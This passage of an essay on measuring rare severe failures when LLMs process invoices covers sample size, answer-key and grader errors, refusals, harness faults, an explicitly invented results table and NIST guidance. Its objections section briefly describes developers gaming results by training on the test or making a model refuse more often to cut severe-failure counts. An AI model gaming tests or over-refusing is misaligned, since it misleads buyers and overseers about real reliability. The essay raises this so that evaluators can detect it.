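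Suppose the two models' failure chances on each invoice have a correlation of 0.5. When the full model fails severely on an invoice, the mini would then also fail a little over 40% of the time. With five runs each, the test would need about 3,000 invoices instead of 4,700. The company can't know this correlation in advance, so it keeps to 4,700 invoices. If the correlation turns out to be 0.5, the test's power rises from 80% to about 94%.

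Miller's example of this calculation contains an error, though the formula is correct. Miller calculates that 969 questions are needed to detect a three-point difference between two models, using a V of 1/9. The example's assumptions actually give a V of 1/12, which reduces the number to 727. Free software, including the library described in *evalci* (2026), now handles both pairing and clustering.

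A more ambitious approach is to fit a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of every item and the ability of every language model. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) describe this method in a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST tried it on 22 language models and three benchmarks and reports that it often measures uncertainty more precisely. With only a dozen severe failures, though, the results would depend heavily on the assumed spread of difficulty.

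### Checking the answer key

When real failures are this rare, a few errors in the answer key can create more false failures than there are real ones. If nine of the 4,700 payments in the key are wrong by $1,000 or more, and both models read those invoices properly, each model gets 45 false severe failures. The full model's count rises from 24 to 69 and the mini's from 71 to 116, so the mini appears to fail 1.7 times as often as the full model instead of three times.

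This error rate would be low by the standards of published tests. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples from fifteen older benchmarks to make what they call platinum benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected bad answers and removed bad questions, including 26 of 300 school word problems from GSM8K. About half of the models' errors on that sample came from faults in the benchmark. For SVAMP, another set of word problems, the share was 77%.

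Real failures remained, and smaller models had more of them. The table shows the average share of cleaned text questions that each model got wrong.

| Full model | Wrong | Smaller variant | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.4% | GPT-4o mini | 6.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.1% | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.2% | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.0% |
| o1-preview | 2.5% | o1-mini | 3.0% |

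The smaller variant did worse in every pair, by a factor of 1.2 to 6.4. These models are now old, and the counts weight every error equally, so the results are weak evidence about severe failures today. But they are among the few side-by-side comparisons in which people checked every failure.

The method misses a bad question if every model agrees with the wrong answer in the key. The company therefore has reviewers check all apparent severe failures and a random sample of invoices that both models passed, without telling them which model produced which answer. When the company finds a wrong key, it corrects the key and marks all ten runs again.

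The physics audit by Ansari and colleagues found similar faults in newer tests. Statistics can help the company choose which answers to check. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) flagged items where the pattern of models' answers looked wrong, and 81% of these were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. An answer key and its checker can share a mistake, as *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) found in tests of decisions based on written policies. If the company takes both the key and the check from its own ledger, it will miss old bookkeeping errors.

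### Measuring the grader's mistakes

The company's software can compare a proposed payment with the answer key, but many tasks need another model to judge the answers. If that judge wrongly flagged 0.2% of good answers as severe failures, the measured rates would be about 0.3% for the full model and 0.5% for the smaller one, and two-thirds of the full model's apparent failures would be false. People can correct this by reviewing every flagged answer, perhaps a few hundred in this case.

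Failures that the judge misses are harder to find. Checking the judge against human verdicts on a representative sample, as the International Network recommends, is almost useless for rare failures. If human reviewers read 500 of the full model's answers, there is a 61% chance that none contains a severe failure, in which case they would learn nothing about how many the judge misses.

A better test is to plant severe errors in otherwise normal answers. If the grader catches 196 of 200 planted errors, its detection rate is probably between 95% and 99.5%, as long as the planted errors resemble real ones. The tester can then divide the confirmed failure rate by the detection rate. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also cites work by Feng and colleagues on calibrating an imperfect judge to certify that a failure rate is below a limit.

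### Refusals, cut-off answers and broken software

A refusal does less harm than a wrong payment, so the company counts refusals and cut-off answers separately. In the results below, the mini has three times as many severe failures as the full model, but only twice as many if refusals and cut-off answers count as severe too. Broadwater's definition of failure also groups gibberish and answers that the judge couldn't classify with harmful ones.

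The company does not count faults in the harness, the software that sends the questions and collects the answers, as model failures. It reruns those attempts and publishes how many there were. If the connection tends to time out when a model reasons for too long, silently dropping those runs would remove some of the hardest invoices from the test.

Some faults produce no error message. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes tests of how models cope with formatting changes, in which the changes never reached the scoring software. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, this happened with every change. A model would have looked perfectly robust because it was answering the original question each time.

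### The finished report

All the figures here are invented. Each model completed 23,500 runs, five on each of 4,700 invoices, at its default reasoning effort. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Result | Full model | Mini variant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct payments (typical score) | 97.0% (96.6–97.4) | 95.0% (94.5–95.5) |
| pass^5 (all five runs correct) | 93.4% (92.7–94.1) | 88.9% (88.0–89.8) |
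| Invoices with 5 correct runs | 4,390 | 4,180 |
| Invoices with 4 correct runs | 150 | 250 |
| Invoices with 1 to 3 correct runs | 110 | 190 |
| Invoices with no correct runs | 50 | 80 |
| Level 1, minor | 470 runs, 2.0% (1.7–2.3) | 752 runs, 3.2% (2.8–3.6) |
| Level 2, moderate | 141 runs, 0.60% (0.44–0.80) | 235 runs, 1.00% (0.79–1.25) |
| Level 3, severe | 24 runs, 0.10% (0.04–0.20) | 71 runs, 0.30% (0.19–0.45) |
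| Level 4, critical | None seen, at most 0.064% | None seen, at most 0.064% |
| Refused | 47 runs | 23 runs |
| Cut off | 23 runs | 94 runs |
| Harness faults, rerun | 31 | 38 |

In an invoice-by-invoice comparison, the mini's severe-failure rate is 0.20 points higher than the full model's, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.31. The reviewers corrected nine answer keys, and the grader caught 196 of 200 planted severe errors.

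The severity intervals use a design effect of 3, which treats the 23,500 runs as about 7,800 independent ones. Without that adjustment, the full model's interval for severe failures would shrink to 0.07–0.15%. The company saw no critical failures, so it can't estimate how correlated they are across repeats. It instead applies the 3/n rule to the 4,700 invoices, which gives a valid limit however correlated the repeats are. Using all 23,500 runs would give an unsupported limit of 0.013%.

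The report also gives some of the worst outputs.

| What happened | Full model | Mini variant |
|---|---|---|
| Entered a $4,300 credit note as a payment | 5 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 runs |
| Read "12.500,00", a European way of writing 12,500, as 12.50 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Paid another supplier with a similar name | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Severe failures occurred on 11 invoices for the full model and 36 for the mini. Seven of the mini's invoices failed severely in at least four runs and account for 32 of its 71 severe failures. The full model had two such invoices, which account for 9 of its 24 severe failures. If simple rules for credit notes and number formats prevented all of these repeated failures, the mini would have 39 severe failures left and the full model 15, so the mini would still be 2.6 times as likely to fail severely. Without those rules, at 100,000 invoices a year, the company could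 expect about 100 severe mistakes with the full model and 300 with the mini, and it can weigh the extra 200 against the difference in price.

### What official guidance asks for

Parts of this plan overlap with two official documents from July 2026, the International Network's guideline for outside evaluators and a draft NIST template for describing models to the public (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*).

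| Part of the plan | International Network | NIST template |
|---|---|---|
| Several runs per item | Recommended, no number given | No separate field |
| Calculating the sample size | Recommended where possible | No separate field |
| Confidence intervals | Recommended | Optional |
| Worst-case results | Suggested for assessing risk | No separate field |
| Checking the grader against people | Recommended | No separate field |
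| Known weaknesses | Sort failures by type while debugging | Recommended if users might not notice them |
| Severity scale fixed in advance | Not included | Not included |
| Upper limit when no failure occurs | Not included | Not included |

The International Network gets closer to what a buyer needs. It also asks evaluators to record the provider and reasoning effort, keep full logs, and check for signs that the provider is serving a degraded copy of the model. But it mainly covers capability tests and excludes the interpretation of results, so an evaluator could follow it carefully and still publish only an average with an error bar.

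The NIST template requires much less. A developer's document can conform to it without any test results, because evaluation is optional in the basic template and only recommended in the default version. However, Amironesei and Dunietz let anyone write a profile, which is a stricter version for a particular use that can make optional fields compulsory and add new ones. For example, an accountants' association could require severe-failure counts for any model sold for handling payments.

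In January 2026, NIST also published a draft on how to run automated benchmarks, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2), which describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by the researchers who did the agent reliability study, objects that the draft treats repeated runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers want repeats to be a basic requirement, and they ask for the variance on each task and the distribution of severity. The draft does list worst-case measurement, but as an emerging practice.

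Hochlehnert and colleagues compiled the settings behind published scores on one mathematics competition and found that developers averaged over anywhere from 1 to 64 runs.

### The case against reporting this way

The obvious objection to this plan is its cost. The invoice test costs $56,000. A long agent task can cost far more than 20 cents per run, and at $5 per run, the same 47,000 runs would cost $235,000. Amironesei and Dunietz add that documentation takes staff time and can delay a release, but can also save work later. A small developer with several models and frequent updates can't repeat the full plan for each one.

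A developer that runs only a smaller test can still report its results. If it saw no severe failures on 500 different items, it can publish an upper limit of 0.6% at no extra cost. The large test is worth paying for when a severe failure is expensive. A company facing 200 additional payment errors a year, each of at least $1,000, would quickly recover the test's $56,000 cost by avoiding them, even if it could have got most of the lost money back.

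Developers may also game whatever results buyers start to read. They could train on the test, choose an easy population or define "severe" so narrowly that nothing qualifies. They could also make a model refuse more often, which lowers the severe count without improving any answers. Ordinary benchmarks already suffer from selective reporting. Hochlehnert and colleagues reran several small reasoning models under common conditions and found that many claimed improvements fell within the original model's run-to-run variation.

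Counting refusals separately exposes the last of these tricks. Keeping the test items private and publishing the plan before the test limit the others, and the International Network describes this kind of preregistration as best practice. A developer could still run the test several times in secret and publish the best result, so the figures are more credible when an outsider runs the test.

The hardest objection to answer is that severity depends on the user. A $1,000 error may be trivial to a bank but ruinous to a café, so no developer can set one scale for every customer. Publishing the number of errors at each severity level helps, because buyers can apply their own weights, which a single severity score wouldn't allow. But it doesn't help a café that needs to know about $200 errors if they are counted together with $900 errors. For that, the developer would have to release the individual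 outputs, or the café would have to mark a few hundred of its own invoices and accept a much wider confidence interval.
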